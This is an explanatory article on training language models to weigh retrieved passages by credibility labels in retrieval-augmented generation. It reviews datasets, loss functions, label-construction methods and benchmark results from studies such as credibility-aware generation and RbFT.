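# Fine-tuning language models to discount low-credibility context

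## What does it mean to discount a passage, and why train a model to do it?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives a question along with documents found by a search, and uses them to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) named the method, which combines what a model learned in training with a searchable collection of text. Chatbots that search the web before replying work the same way. In both cases, the search returns some text that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant, and a model that bases its answer on that text will repeat its errors.

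Discounting a passage means giving it less influence on the answer because it is less credible, without necessarily ignoring it. People do this without much thought when they read search results. Researchers have tried to teach language models to do it by training them on synthetic examples in which each passage has a credibility label and the target answer follows the reliable passages.

### One question, four passages

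Suppose someone asks a chatbot what time the city museum closes on Thursdays. A search adds four passages to the model's prompt, each a retrieved document or part of one. The museum's own visitor page, updated last week, gives 6 p.m. A 2019 travel guide gives 9 p.m., which was right at the time. A forum post gives 5 p.m., which was never right. The last passage is a news story about the museum's new wing that doesn't include opening hours.

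A model has three kinds of evidence for judging how much to trust a passage. The first is a credibility label, such as high, medium or low, that the system's builder attaches to each passage. The second is the passage's content, such as the old date on the guide or the lack of sources in the forum post. The third is parametric knowledge, which is what the model knows from training and can state without any passage.

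Each of these can mislead. Researchers who know which passages are correct can set gold labels, but a working system has to estimate its labels and will get some wrong. A liar can write a fluent page that looks well sourced, and the model's memory can become outdated. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that an outdated passage may look more believable because it agrees with what the model learned from years of old text. If the training data was full of old guidebooks, for example, the model's memory and an outdated passage may both support the museum's former closing time before the model reads the visitor page.

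Most of this training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained further to reproduce given target answers. A training example might contain the museum question, the four passages with their labels, and the target "6 p.m." Training then adjusts the model's weights so that each word of the target becomes more probable given everything before it. The aim is for the model to learn the rule behind the targets from thousands of such examples and apply it to questions it has never seen.

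Researchers often score the result by exact match, which counts an answer as right if it matches the reference answer or, in some tests, contains it. If the reference answer is "6 p.m.", then "The museum closes at 6 p.m." fails the strict test but passes the looser one. The looser test also accepts "either 6 p.m. or 9 p.m.", even though that answer doesn't choose between the two times.

### Irrelevant, outdated and false

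The three bad passages in the museum example have different faults, and a model should treat them differently. The news story is irrelevant. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict test, under which a passage is relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question. A passage about the right museum can still fail that test, and such a passage is harder for a model than one on another subject. An irrelevant passage should have no influence, however reputable its source.

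*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes outdated evidence from false evidence by whether it was ever true. By this test, the travel guide is outdated and the forum post is false. The difference matters in practice because an outdated passage often has a date that suggests it may no longer be true, while a false passage may have no such sign. The outdated passage also remains the best evidence for a question about 2019.

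Outdated passages may also be the more common problem. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) covers 458 queries and their top Google results, which expert annotators sorted using a scheme from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025). The results disagreed for 62 queries because the answer had changed over time, and for only 5 because some sources were wrong. These counts are not estimates for the whole web, since some of the queries came from question sets built around changing answers, and a query whose results all repeat the same falsehood would be labeled "no conflict". Still, a method tested only on invented falsehoods may address the rarer problem.

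### How much less should a weak source count?

Probability theory provides a standard for discounting a passage. Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, all equally likely initially. A high-credibility source is right 90% of the time and a low-credibility source 40%, and when either is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the three wrong answers. These numbers are illustrative, but the method for combining them is established. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) describe it in *Data Fusion* for databases that contradict each other.

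If a source has accuracy *a* and there are *n* wrong answers, the source gives the true answer with probability *a* and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − *a*)/*n*. Its support therefore multiplies the weight of an answer by the ratio of the two:

*n* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

The support from the high source is 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27, and the support from a low source is 3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2. To calculate each answer's probability, we start with a weight of 1, multiply it by any support the answer receives, and divide by the total weight of all the answers.

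| Passages in the prompt | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high for A, three independent low for B | 27 | 8 | 73% | 22% |
| One high for A, five independent low for B | 27 | 32 | 44% | 52% |
| One high for A, five copies of one low text for B | 27 | 2 | 87% | 6% |
| No high source, three independent low for B | 1 | 8 | 9% | 73% |

A model that follows the rule "ignore everything marked low" gets different results. When three low sources contradict the high source, the model still picks the right answer, but it is too confident (90% instead of 73%). When five do, it picks the less probable answer. When there is no high source, it has no evidence to use, although three low sources that agree independently are about as good as the first row's high source with three low ones against it.

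Ignoring a source completely is correct only when it is as accurate as blind guessing, which is right 1/(1 + *n*) of the time, or 25% here. If the source is less accurate than that, its support for an answer is evidence against the answer.

The third row depends on whether the sources are independent. Five copies of one text should count as one source, and counting them as five would reverse the conclusion. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and two of the databases copy from a third. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. A model that responds to repetition alone would make the same mistake whenever one false story has spread to many sites.

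Real prompts don't include these accuracies. A passage is just labelled "low", and the model has to learn from its training examples how much to trust it, so what it learns depends heavily on how those examples are built. If every low-labelled passage in the training set is wrong, the rule that fits the data best is to ignore such passages, or even to treat their claims as evidence for the opposite. Nothing in the data would then teach the kind of discounting shown in the table.

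### Why general instruction tuning does not settle the matter

The easiest approach would be to put credibility labels in the prompt and rely on the model to use them. Pan and colleagues tried this and found that even ChatGPT had limited sensitivity to the labels, so they proposed credibility-aware generation, which fine-tunes the model on labelled passages.

Developers turn a raw ("base") language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. This teaches the model to do what the user wants, but it could also teach it to believe what the user supplies. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a persuasive paragraph arguing for a wrong option. For each model, they kept the questions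 it answered correctly without the paragraph, then measured how often adding the paragraph switched the model's answer to the wrong option. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, with the paragraph in three positions in the conversation.

The table gives the percentage of answers that switched, first for the base model and then for the tuned one. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

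| Model | Same message as the question | Separate user message | Separate assistant message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9 → 67.1 | 52.3 → 77.3 | 66.4 → 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 88.2 | 52.7 → 92.4 | 65.9 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 84.6 | 78.7 → 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8 → 54.6 | 54.6 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 82.9 |

Susceptibility rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It also rose in all four models on the other two question sets when the text was in a separate user message. All four base models were easiest to mislead through the assistant's turn, but after tuning, three of them were easiest to mislead through the user's turn.

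Part of the rise could come from tuned models following instructions better, since the standing instructions were to answer "based on the document". Han and colleagues also ran a version that instructed the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect. Relative to its earlier value, susceptibility on Natural Questions then fell by 69.1% in GPT-4o and by 20.1% in GPT-4o mini, but it hardly changed in the four open models. Obedience to the original wording therefore probably doesn't fully explain the rise, at least in the smaller models.

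Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters a false statement and then an unfinished sentence to complete, with no chat format and no instruction to rely on the text. When the falsehood was a single sentence, such as one asserting that Lionel Messi plays basketball, tuning made the models much more resistant. Llama followed the falsehood on 67.5% of prompts before tuning and 26.3% after, and the drops for Qwen and Gemma were similar. When the same falsehood came as a coherent passage with supporting detail, the effect nearly vanished, with Llama following it on 98.3% of prompts before tuning and 95.4% after.

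Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, likewise found that tuned models usually follow false one-line claims less than base models do, though the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more. The stage of training may matter too. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked Llama2-7B through instruction tuning and found that its reliance on passages that contradict its memory rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. They attribute the rise to examples the model cannot answer without the passage, which produce its largest errors early on and so train it to use the passage. They attribute the fall to what happens once the model has learned those examples: the remaining gains come from examples where the passage repeats what the model already knows, so it can answer equally well from memory.

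So we can't conclude that instruction tuning makes models more likely to follow false text in general. But retrieved passages are usually paragraphs rather than one-liners, and on paragraphs the results of Han and Pandere are closer than they first appear, because the tuned models in both studies followed the false text most of the time. Any effect of general tuning on a model's reliance on its prompt is a side effect, since none of these datasets was built to teach which passages deserve trust.

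### Training models to follow the text

Li and colleagues trained models for what looks like the opposite goal, because they worried about models that ignore their prompts. Retraining a large model each time a fact changes is expensive. Putting the new fact in the prompt is far easier, but it only works if the model uses that fact. They set a fixed order of priority: relevant context first, then the model's own knowledge, then irrelevant context.

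Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, teaches this order with two kinds of training data. For the top of the order, they used counterfactual passages, which they had altered to support a wrong answer. In a passage about Warsaw Pact officials meeting to dissolve the alliance, for example, they changed the country from Hungary to Russia and made Russia the target answer. For the bottom, they paired questions with irrelevant passages, and the target was the answer the model had given without a passage before fine-tuning. The model also had to state whether its answer came from the context.

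On PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, this training produced answers that followed a counterfactual passage 24 times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did, and made the model six times as good at ignoring irrelevant passages. The training barely changed what the model answered without a passage. When asked the training questions alone, it gave the counterfactual answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before. Li and colleagues also traced part of the original problem to careless data. When the passage does not support the target answer in a training example, the model learns to ignore passages. Work on this kind of training continues with *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of altered passages with target answers that match the alterations.

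The right aim depends on who vouches for the text. If a company loads this month's price list into its support chatbot, the model should follow the list over anything it remembers. It should also follow the text when the question is about the text itself, as with a contract or a novel. But nobody has vouched for the results of an open web search, so a model that follows whatever looks relevant risks repeating falsehoods. Scepticism can also cause errors, since, as Pandere and colleagues note, a model that resists one-line falsehoods may also reject a short but genuine correction.

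Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue for a position in between, which they call situated faithfulness, meaning that the model should answer correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. They average the model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided would average 50% if it always followed the passage (100% with true passages and 0% with false ones) and 60% if it always ignored the passage. The highest possible average is 80%, because a false passage cannot help with a question that the model could not answer unaided. Ignoring every passage therefore scores higher than following every passage, even though it requires no discernment, the ability to trust true passages more than false ones. If nine passages in ten were true, however, the model that always followed them would be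 right 90% of the time, and the model that ignored them would still be right 60% of the time. Results for discounting should report accuracy with true and false passages separately, because a single average can hide this difference.

The two training aims also conflict. For the Warsaw Pact question with the altered passage, Li's method sets the target "Russia", while training for scepticism sets "Hungary". A model can't satisfy both targets for the same input. Adding a credibility label removes the contradiction because the inputs then differ. Li and colleagues suggested something similar, which was to rank several sources by trustworthiness and place the model's own knowledge above some of them and below others. A strict ranking is cruder than discounting, though, because under it no number of independent weak sources could outweigh one strong one.

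## How is a training set with credibility labels built?

To teach a model what a credibility label means, developers need thousands of questions with labeled passages. Pan and colleagues built their training set automatically from existing datasets. A search model labeled the passages, and GPT-3.5 then wrote new target answers that referred to the labels. This is much cheaper than having people judge every passage, but both steps limit what a model can learn from the data.

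### From old questions to labelled passages

The starting material is a mix of dialogues and question sets. Some of the question sets come with a text that contains the answer, while others expect the system to find one. The appendix to the paper gives these counts:

| Dataset | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles | 5,287 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT that users shared | 3,426 |
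| NewsQA | Questions about news articles | 2,135 |
| ELI5 | Questions that call for a long explanation | 2,000 |
| WikiQA | Search queries with sentences from Wikipedia | 1,040 |
| QAMPARI | Questions with many correct answers | 1,000 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research | 12,552 |

The rows add up to 27,440, but Pan and colleagues put the total at about 15,000. Without PubMedQA the sum is 14,888, so they may have left that dataset out of the count, or out of the training. Their code repository links to the training data, but its front page gives no count that would resolve this. Including all of PubMedQA would make 46% of the examples biomedical and reduce HotpotQA's share from 36% to 19%.

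Pan and colleagues split the texts into whole documents and single sentences, so that the training data includes labels on long and short passages. A retriever called SPLADE then scores each passage against the question. It turns both into lists of weighted words, which can include related words that the texts don't contain. It then multiplies the two weights of each word that appears in both lists and adds up the products. A high score means that the passage is about the same things as the question.

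The last step is to divide the scores into high, medium and low, with either the same number of passages at each level or score bands of equal width. Pan and colleagues preferred levels to raw scores because levels are easier for a model to learn and less sensitive to small scoring errors. They also tried a ten-level scale on four models without credibility training, and results got worse in 12 of 16 comparisons. LLaMA-2-7B lost 9.1 points on HotpotQA but gained 8.8 on another question set. Because these models had never learned to use labels, the test doesn't show whether a trained model would benefit from a finer scale.

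### One example from question to target

This example illustrates the whole process, using real facts but made-up passages and scores. The question is "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", and the correct answer is Denmark.

| Passage | Score | Label by equal count | Label by equal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, which opened in 1973. | 24 | High | High |
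| The firm Snøhetta designed the Oslo Opera House. | 14 | High | Medium |
| Utzon was born in Copenhagen, Denmark, in 1918. | 13 | Medium | Medium |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. | 9 | Medium | Low |
| Verdi's opera *Aida* had its premiere in Cairo. | 4 | Low | Low |
| Denmark won the European football championship in 1992. | 3 | Low | Low |

Equal count puts two passages at each level. Equal interval divides the range from 3 to 24 into bands of seven points, so a passage must score at least 17 for "high" and at least 10 for "medium". The two methods label the Oslo passage differently, but that passage doesn't help answer the question. Neither method gives the top label to the passage that contains the answer, because that passage never mentions the opera house. This can easily happen with questions that need two facts, since the second fact may share few words with the question.

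With equal-interval labels, the model's input consists of the question and the six passages, each after a prefix such as "High credibility of text:". In the test files that Pan and colleagues released, the labelled passages are in random order, so a model can't infer a passage's label from its position. The same instruction at the top of every prompt explains that credibility "reflects the relevance and accuracy" of each article.

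To produce the target, GPT-3.5 receives the same question and labelled passages together with the correct answer, and writes an explanation that takes both content and credibility into account. The template that Pan and colleagues show discusses the high-credibility document first, then the medium one, then the low one, and states the answer at the end. For our example, the result might be:

> According to the high-credibility document, Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. One medium-credibility document gives his birthplace as Copenhagen, Denmark, and the other is about the Oslo Opera House, a different building. The low-credibility documents don't help with the question, so I believe the answer is Denmark.

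This paragraph replaces the original one-word target, "Denmark".

### What the training rewards

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the base models LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on this data. They trained for three epochs (passes through the examples) at a learning rate of 1e-5 (the learning rate scales each adjustment to the model's weights). They used two A100 graphics processors, which is little hardware by the standards of language-model training.

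The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

*L*(θ) = − Σₜ log *p*θ( *y*ₜ | *x*, {(*c*ⱼ, *d*ⱼ)}, *y*₍<ₜ₎ )

Here *x* is the question, *d*ⱼ is a passage and *c*ⱼ is its label. The target is the sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) *y*₁, *y*₂, …, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is all the tokens before the current one. θ is the model's weights. The model receives the question and the labelled passages, and training penalises it for giving target tokens low probabilities. A token with a predicted probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with 10% adds 2.30.

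The formula treats the credibility labels like any other input text, so the model learns to use them only as far as they help it predict the target. If the target in our example were the single word "Denmark", the labels wouldn't help, because only one of the six passages gives Utzon's birthplace and the model could find the answer there without them.

The long explanation partly fixes this, because the model has to connect each label with its passage to predict that the words "high credibility document" lead into a sentence about Utzon's design. But only one of the explanation's 64 words is the answer, and most of the others describe the passages, so the answer makes up little of the training loss. A model can become very good at reporting the labels without learning to use them to choose between two competing answers.

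For that, it needs examples in which passages compete. Suppose a high passage and a low passage give different answers, and nothing else separates them. If the high one is right in a share *p* of the training examples, and the model gives its answer a probability *q*, the average loss on the answer is:

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The average loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 80%, the loss is 0.50 for a model that trusts the high passage 80% of the time, 0.69 for one that treats the two passages alike, and 0.93 for one that trusts the high passage 99% of the time. Training can therefore teach a model to discount low-credibility passages, but the dataset determines how much. If high labels are less reliable after deployment than they were in training, the model will trust them too much.

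In Pan's data, this share is a by-product of how SPLADE ranks passages and where the cuts fall. In the version of HotpotQA that Pan and colleagues use for testing, each question has ten passages, two of which support the answer. If we divide the ten as evenly as possible among three levels, at least three get the top label, so at least one of those is a distractor even when the ranking is perfect. An imperfect ranking can also put supporting passages at lower levels, as happened with the Utzon passage.

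These errors may help by stopping the model from learning that anything below "high" is useless. They are also large. When Pan and colleagues tested their 7B model with gold labels instead of SPLADE's, its average score on three question sets rose from 46.6% to 61.0%.

### The explainer already knows the answer

Giving GPT-3.5 the correct answer was practical because existing models made poor use of credibility labels. A model that had to work out the answer from the labels would have written many bad explanations for the training set. Given the answer, GPT-3.5 doesn't have to judge which passages to trust. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, it only has to write a coherent explanation based on the document that contains the answer.

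I think this makes it harder to call the explanations reasoning about credibility. If the Utzon passage had a low credibility label, GPT-3.5 would still have to end with "Denmark", and it could explain just as fluently why that passage settles the question. The fine-tuned model then learns to imitate justifications written for an answer that was already known, although it has to find the answer itself.

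An alternative would be to hide the answer from the explainer and keep only the explanations that still reach it. But GPT-3.5 uses credibility labels poorly, so most of the remaining examples would probably be ones that didn't need the labels.

The template may still help a model that learns only to discuss the high-credibility passages before answering. The model's answer depends on what it has already written, so it might lean towards those passages. This would be a cruder habit than weighing the evidence.

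### Relevance labels and truth labels

The biggest problem with this data is that the labels measure relevance rather than truth. SPLADE scores how well a passage matches the question, and a false passage can match perfectly. In the museum example, the forum post with the wrong closing time is just as relevant as the museum's own page, so both could get a high label. Conversely, text labelled "low" is often accurate. When the method splits a news article into sentences, it labels some "low" and others "high", even though the same reporter wrote them all and they may all be true. The standing instruction describes credibility as relevance and accuracy, but the labelling step doesn't check accuracy.

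*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines credibility as the extent to which a text is free from misinformation, and scores it separately from relevance. It also scores individual claims (a subject, a relation and an object), because one false statement can appear in an otherwise accurate document. The method involves no fine-tuning. A language model estimates the credibility scores, so these are not gold labels either.

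Pan and colleagues do use a broader idea of credibility in their tests. There, a passage begins with a relevance level *R* from 1 (low) to 3 (high), loses levels as it ages, and can never rank above its source. With *T* for the passage's age when someone asks the question, *h* for the time that news on the topic stays current, and *S* for the reliability of the source, the rule is:

credibility = min( max(*R* − ⌊*T*/*h*⌋, 1), *S* )

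The brackets around *T*/*h* mean rounding down. A language model chooses *h* three times from five options between one week and six months, and a vote among the three choices decides the value.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, the question is what position the British politician David Cameron holds. A Reuters report from November 2023 names him as the new foreign minister, and a *Financial Times* story from December 2022 is about a teaching job. A government page describes his earlier time as prime minister, and an AI-generated text from December 2023 says he holds no public office. Suppose the question comes at the end of 2023, *h* is three months, and every passage except the government page has a relevance of 3. The Reuters report is recent, so it keeps its high label, while the *Financial Times* story is a year old and drops to low. The AI-generated text is new and relevant, but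 it is labeled low because its source has a reliability of 1. The government page starts low because its relevance is 1, and it stays low. These labels match the ones in the paper.

If we used relevance alone, as in the training data, three of the four passages would be labeled high, including the false one. In training, "low" marks a passage that doesn't match the question, but in testing it can also mark one that is outdated or comes from a bad source. The test rule combines all three faults into a single scale, so the model can't use a "low" label to identify which of them the passage has.

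### Later recipes

To get labels that reflect truth, researchers can create the false passages themselves. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, sampled 20,000 questions from three standard question sets, keeping a tenth of them for validation. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and replaced each one with a defective passage at a set probability, between 20% and 100%. The defects come in three kinds:

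- A noisy passage is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question. It comes from far down the search results, for example below rank 50.
- An irrelevant passage is a random one from the whole collection.
- A counterfactual passage is a rewrite. A small Llama model invents a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as another person or another date, and then rewrites the original passage around it.

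This gives four labels, one for helpful passages and one for each defect, so a false passage no longer shares a label with an irrelevant one. Tu and colleagues also use the labels differently, keeping them out of the model's input. In one training task the model predicts the label of each passage, and in the other it answers the question from the same kind of mixture without any labels. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on both tasks for two epochs, with the same learning rate and kind of loss as Pan. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

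Even these labels involve some guesswork. Tu and colleagues label every original search result "helps answer the question", but they note that top-ranked results are rarely flawless, so some of these passages don't help.

A separate risk is that the answering task teaches some general distrust. At a replacement probability of 80%, all five passages are defective in about a third of the examples, and at 100% they always are, yet the target is still the correct answer. Li and colleagues warned about this kind of mismatch.

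Invented falsehoods also need checking, because a text that a model wrote to mislead could be true. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a dataset of generated misinformation with separate checks for whether a text seems credible and whether it is factually valid.

Another option is to label the source, which works when nobody has checked the individual claim but requires someone to know which sources are reliable. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected claims on which Google results disagree. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency repeated the story, and the BBC reported that Pogba called it fake. Human annotators rated each source from 1 to 5, and Ge and colleagues compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that reviews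 news outlets. Of the misleading sources that the site flagged as unreliable, the annotators had rated 69.8% as trustworthy. They rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Ge and colleagues built this dataset for testing, but a training set with labels from similar annotators would contain the same mistakes. Even an accurate source label doesn't hold for every claim, since good newspapers sometimes get things wrong.

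*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who can change the credibility labels but not the texts. It proposes a training set that includes every claim twice, once with the original labels and once with "high" and "low" swapped, and keeps the correct verdict the same. The labels therefore carry no information about the verdict, which corresponds to a *p* of 50% in the earlier calculation. A model trained on this data should learn to ignore the labels, which protects it from false ones but also gives up the benefit of accurate ones.

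Pan's data and the swapped data thus train models to treat the same two words in nearly opposite ways. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test design that could keep models from learning either treatment as a blanket rule if developers also used it for training. The design pairs the same question in turn with a verified update, a plausible false update, too little evidence, and an instruction to answer within a counterfactual document. Each version has a note of which source should prevail. Dates, sources and instructions can vary while the candidate answers stay the same, so a model that always trusted or always distrusted the passages would fail on some versions.

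## What does training add to showing the labels?

Developers with credibility labels can put them in the prompt. Fine-tuning takes extra data and computing, so it makes sense only if the trained model gets more out of the same labels. Credibility training greatly improved models from 2023, although we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the labels. Several newer models use correct labels well without this training.

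### The results from 2024

Pan and colleagues tested mainly on questions that need facts from several passages, which were mixed with unhelpful ones. They used 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMHQA and MuSiQue, and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. CAG-7B is LLaMA-2-7B after credibility training. Its training data included other HotpotQA questions, but none from 2WikiMHQA or MuSiQue. The "control" is LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on the same material without labels. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

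| Model | Prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | No labels | 28.0 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Labels | 37.6 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| Control | No labels | 32.4 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| Control | No labels, most relevant passages first | 34.8 | 44.8 | 27.6 |
| Control | Labels | 37.2 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| CAG-7B | Labels | 50.9 | 57.8 | 34.0 |

Adding labels to the prompt nearly halved the original model's score on 2WikiMHQA, while the trained model scored more than three times as high with the same labels. LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger, didn't benefit consistently from labels either. It lost 2 points on HotpotQA and gained about 1 on 2WikiMHQA. With labels, ChatGPT gained 8.8 points on HotpotQA but lost 1.2 on MuSiQue.

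Training helps more when more of the passages are noise. Pan and colleagues also used RGB, a test set that varies the noise ratio. When 20% of the passages were noise, ChatGPT with labels scored 97.3% and CAG-7B scored 96.3%. At 80% noise, ChatGPT fell to 80.7% and CAG-7B to 89.7%.

The advantage also nearly disappears on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. CAG-7B scored 49.6%, while Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2-7B, scored 49.0% with labels but no credibility training.

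### Labels or explanations?

Pan and colleagues trained the control without labels and with the original short answers as targets, whereas CAG-7B learned to read labels and to write an explanation before answering. The control is meant to show what the labels contribute, but either difference could have raised CAG-7B's score.

Explanations could help for reasons unrelated to credibility. For example, writing down the name of the Sydney Opera House's architect first makes it easier to find where the architect was born. Longer answers are also more likely to contain the reference answer. On ASQA, CAG-7B's answers averaged 94 words, while the control's averaged 3.4 words when it had labels.

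CAG-7B's long answers count against it under a stricter test. Jiang and colleagues ran the model on HotpotQA questions with a false passage added, and it scored 5.8% on exact match, which they attribute to excessive explanation. Exact match penalises the format that Pan and colleagues trained the model to use, but the looser score used by Pan and colleagues may rate that format too highly.

Pan and colleagues prompted other models to analyse the content and credibility of each document in a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. ChatGPT's score on HotpotQA rose from 42.2% to 46.0%, compared with 50.9% for CAG-7B. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap. On MuSiQue, ChatGPT rose from 18.2% to 26.2%, well below CAG-7B's 34.0%, and on 2WikiMHQA it didn't improve.

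Vicuna-7B is a closer match for CAG-7B because they share a base model. The reasoning prompt raised Vicuna-7B's 2WikiMHQA score from 26.6% to 50.6%, compared with 57.8% for CAG-7B, but lowered its HotpotQA score from 34.9% to 31.6%. Written reasoning can therefore help almost as much as training, but not reliably.

The order of the passages matters too. The control gained 20 points on 2WikiMHQA when the most relevant passages came first. Sorting gives the model much of the same information as the relevance labels, and it needs no special training. CAG-7B leads the sorted control by 13.0 points on 2WikiMHQA and 6.4 on MuSiQue.

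To separate labels from explanations, researchers would need to train four versions of one model on the same questions:

| | Short answers as targets | Explanations as targets |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in the input | The control | Missing |
| Labels in the input | Missing | CAG-7B |

If the version with explanations but no labels matched CAG-7B, the labels would have added nothing. That version's explanations would have to discuss the passages without mentioning credibility. Researchers could also test the labels without training another model, by shuffling them among the passages in CAG-7B's prompts and measuring how far its score falls.

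### What better labels are worth

The gold-label test comes close to that check, because the model and the passages stay the same and only the labels change. Pan and colleagues marked every passage that supports the answer "high" and everything else "low". CAG-7B's average gain of 14.4 points was very uneven:

| Question set | Estimated labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 62.6 |
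| 2WikiMHQA | 56.2 | 69.8 |
| ASQA | 49.6 | 50.5 |

The 2WikiMHQA score with estimated labels is 57.8 in the main results, and Pan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 10.3 points on average. This is the paper's best evidence that the trained model uses its labels, because the change came from relabelling the passages and explanations alone can't account for it.

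However, gold labels make the task much easier. A MuSiQue question comes with 20 passages, up to 90% of them distractors, and the gold labels mark the few to read. The model can follow these labels without weighing one claim against another. Pan and colleagues also didn't give gold labels to a model without credibility training, so such a model might have gained as much.

### Keeping weak passages or discarding them

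Pan and colleagues argue against deleting the passages that the labels mark as bad, because estimated labels are imprecise and deletion can remove useful text. In the opera house example, the passage with Utzon's birthplace got only a medium label, and a slightly worse score would have made that label low.

One experiment compared CAG-7B, which received every passage, with other models whose prompts omitted the low-labelled passages. CAG-7B did best on all three question sets. But it was also the only model with credibility training, so the comparison can't show that keeping the low-labelled passages is better than deleting them. Testing that would require running CAG-7B both with and without those passages.

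Deleting passages labelled low-credibility, instead of showing them with their labels, raised the untrained LLaMA-2-7B's 2WikiMHQA score from 17.6% to 30.6% but lowered its HotpotQA score from 37.6% to 28.6%. Pan and colleagues also tried keeping only the two most relevant passages, or five for MuSiQue. LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.9 to 6.4 points higher on each question set this way than with all the passages.

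Jiang and colleagues compared showing credibility scores with removing low-scoring passages, using the same untrained models and scores estimated by a language model. Llama3-8B scored 38.5% on HotpotQA when it received every passage with its score, and 38.6% when the system removed passages below a threshold. On the other two question sets, the results for the two methods were identical to the second decimal place. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Such close results suggest that removal changed little in most prompts, perhaps because few passages fell below the threshold, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

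### Newer models with correct labels

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether untrained models can use labels that are always correct. Each prompt contained four Wikipedia passages and one news-style falsehood that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. The real passages had a credibility score of 10 and the false one a score of 1. The table shows the paper's results on Natural Questions and those from a similar test by Jiang and colleagues on HotpotQA. The figures are strict exact match, in percent, and show how much of the accuracy lost to the false passage the credibility scores recovered.

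| Model | Questions | False passage, no scores | False passage, correct scores | No false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | Natural Questions | 11.9 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Natural Questions | 10.5 | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama3-8B | HotpotQA | 19.3 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-7B | HotpotQA | 20.1 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 18.5 | 45.1 | 36.3 |

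Llama2-13B hardly benefited from seeing the labels, which fits what Pan and colleagues found for models of that generation. Llama3-8B recovered 81% of its loss on Natural Questions and 95% on HotpotQA, so a developer using it would have gained little more from training in this setting.

Mistral-7B even did better with a false passage than without one. Deng and colleagues found a similar result, and their explanation may apply here. The generated falsehoods often mention the right answer while denying it, as in a text claiming that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein, not Röntgen. A model that treats the passage as false can then take the right answer from it, but real misinformation won't always include that answer.

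The kind of label matters as well as the model. In Pan and colleagues' tests, relevance labels lowered an untrained Mistral-7B model's HotpotQA score from 28.8% to 27.4%. Those labels were imprecise and ranked many passages, whereas the scores in the newer tests marked a known falsehood. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct scores with estimated ones, Llama3-8B's performance fell from 48.4% to 38.5%. Better labels could therefore improve performance by about ten points for a model that can already use them.

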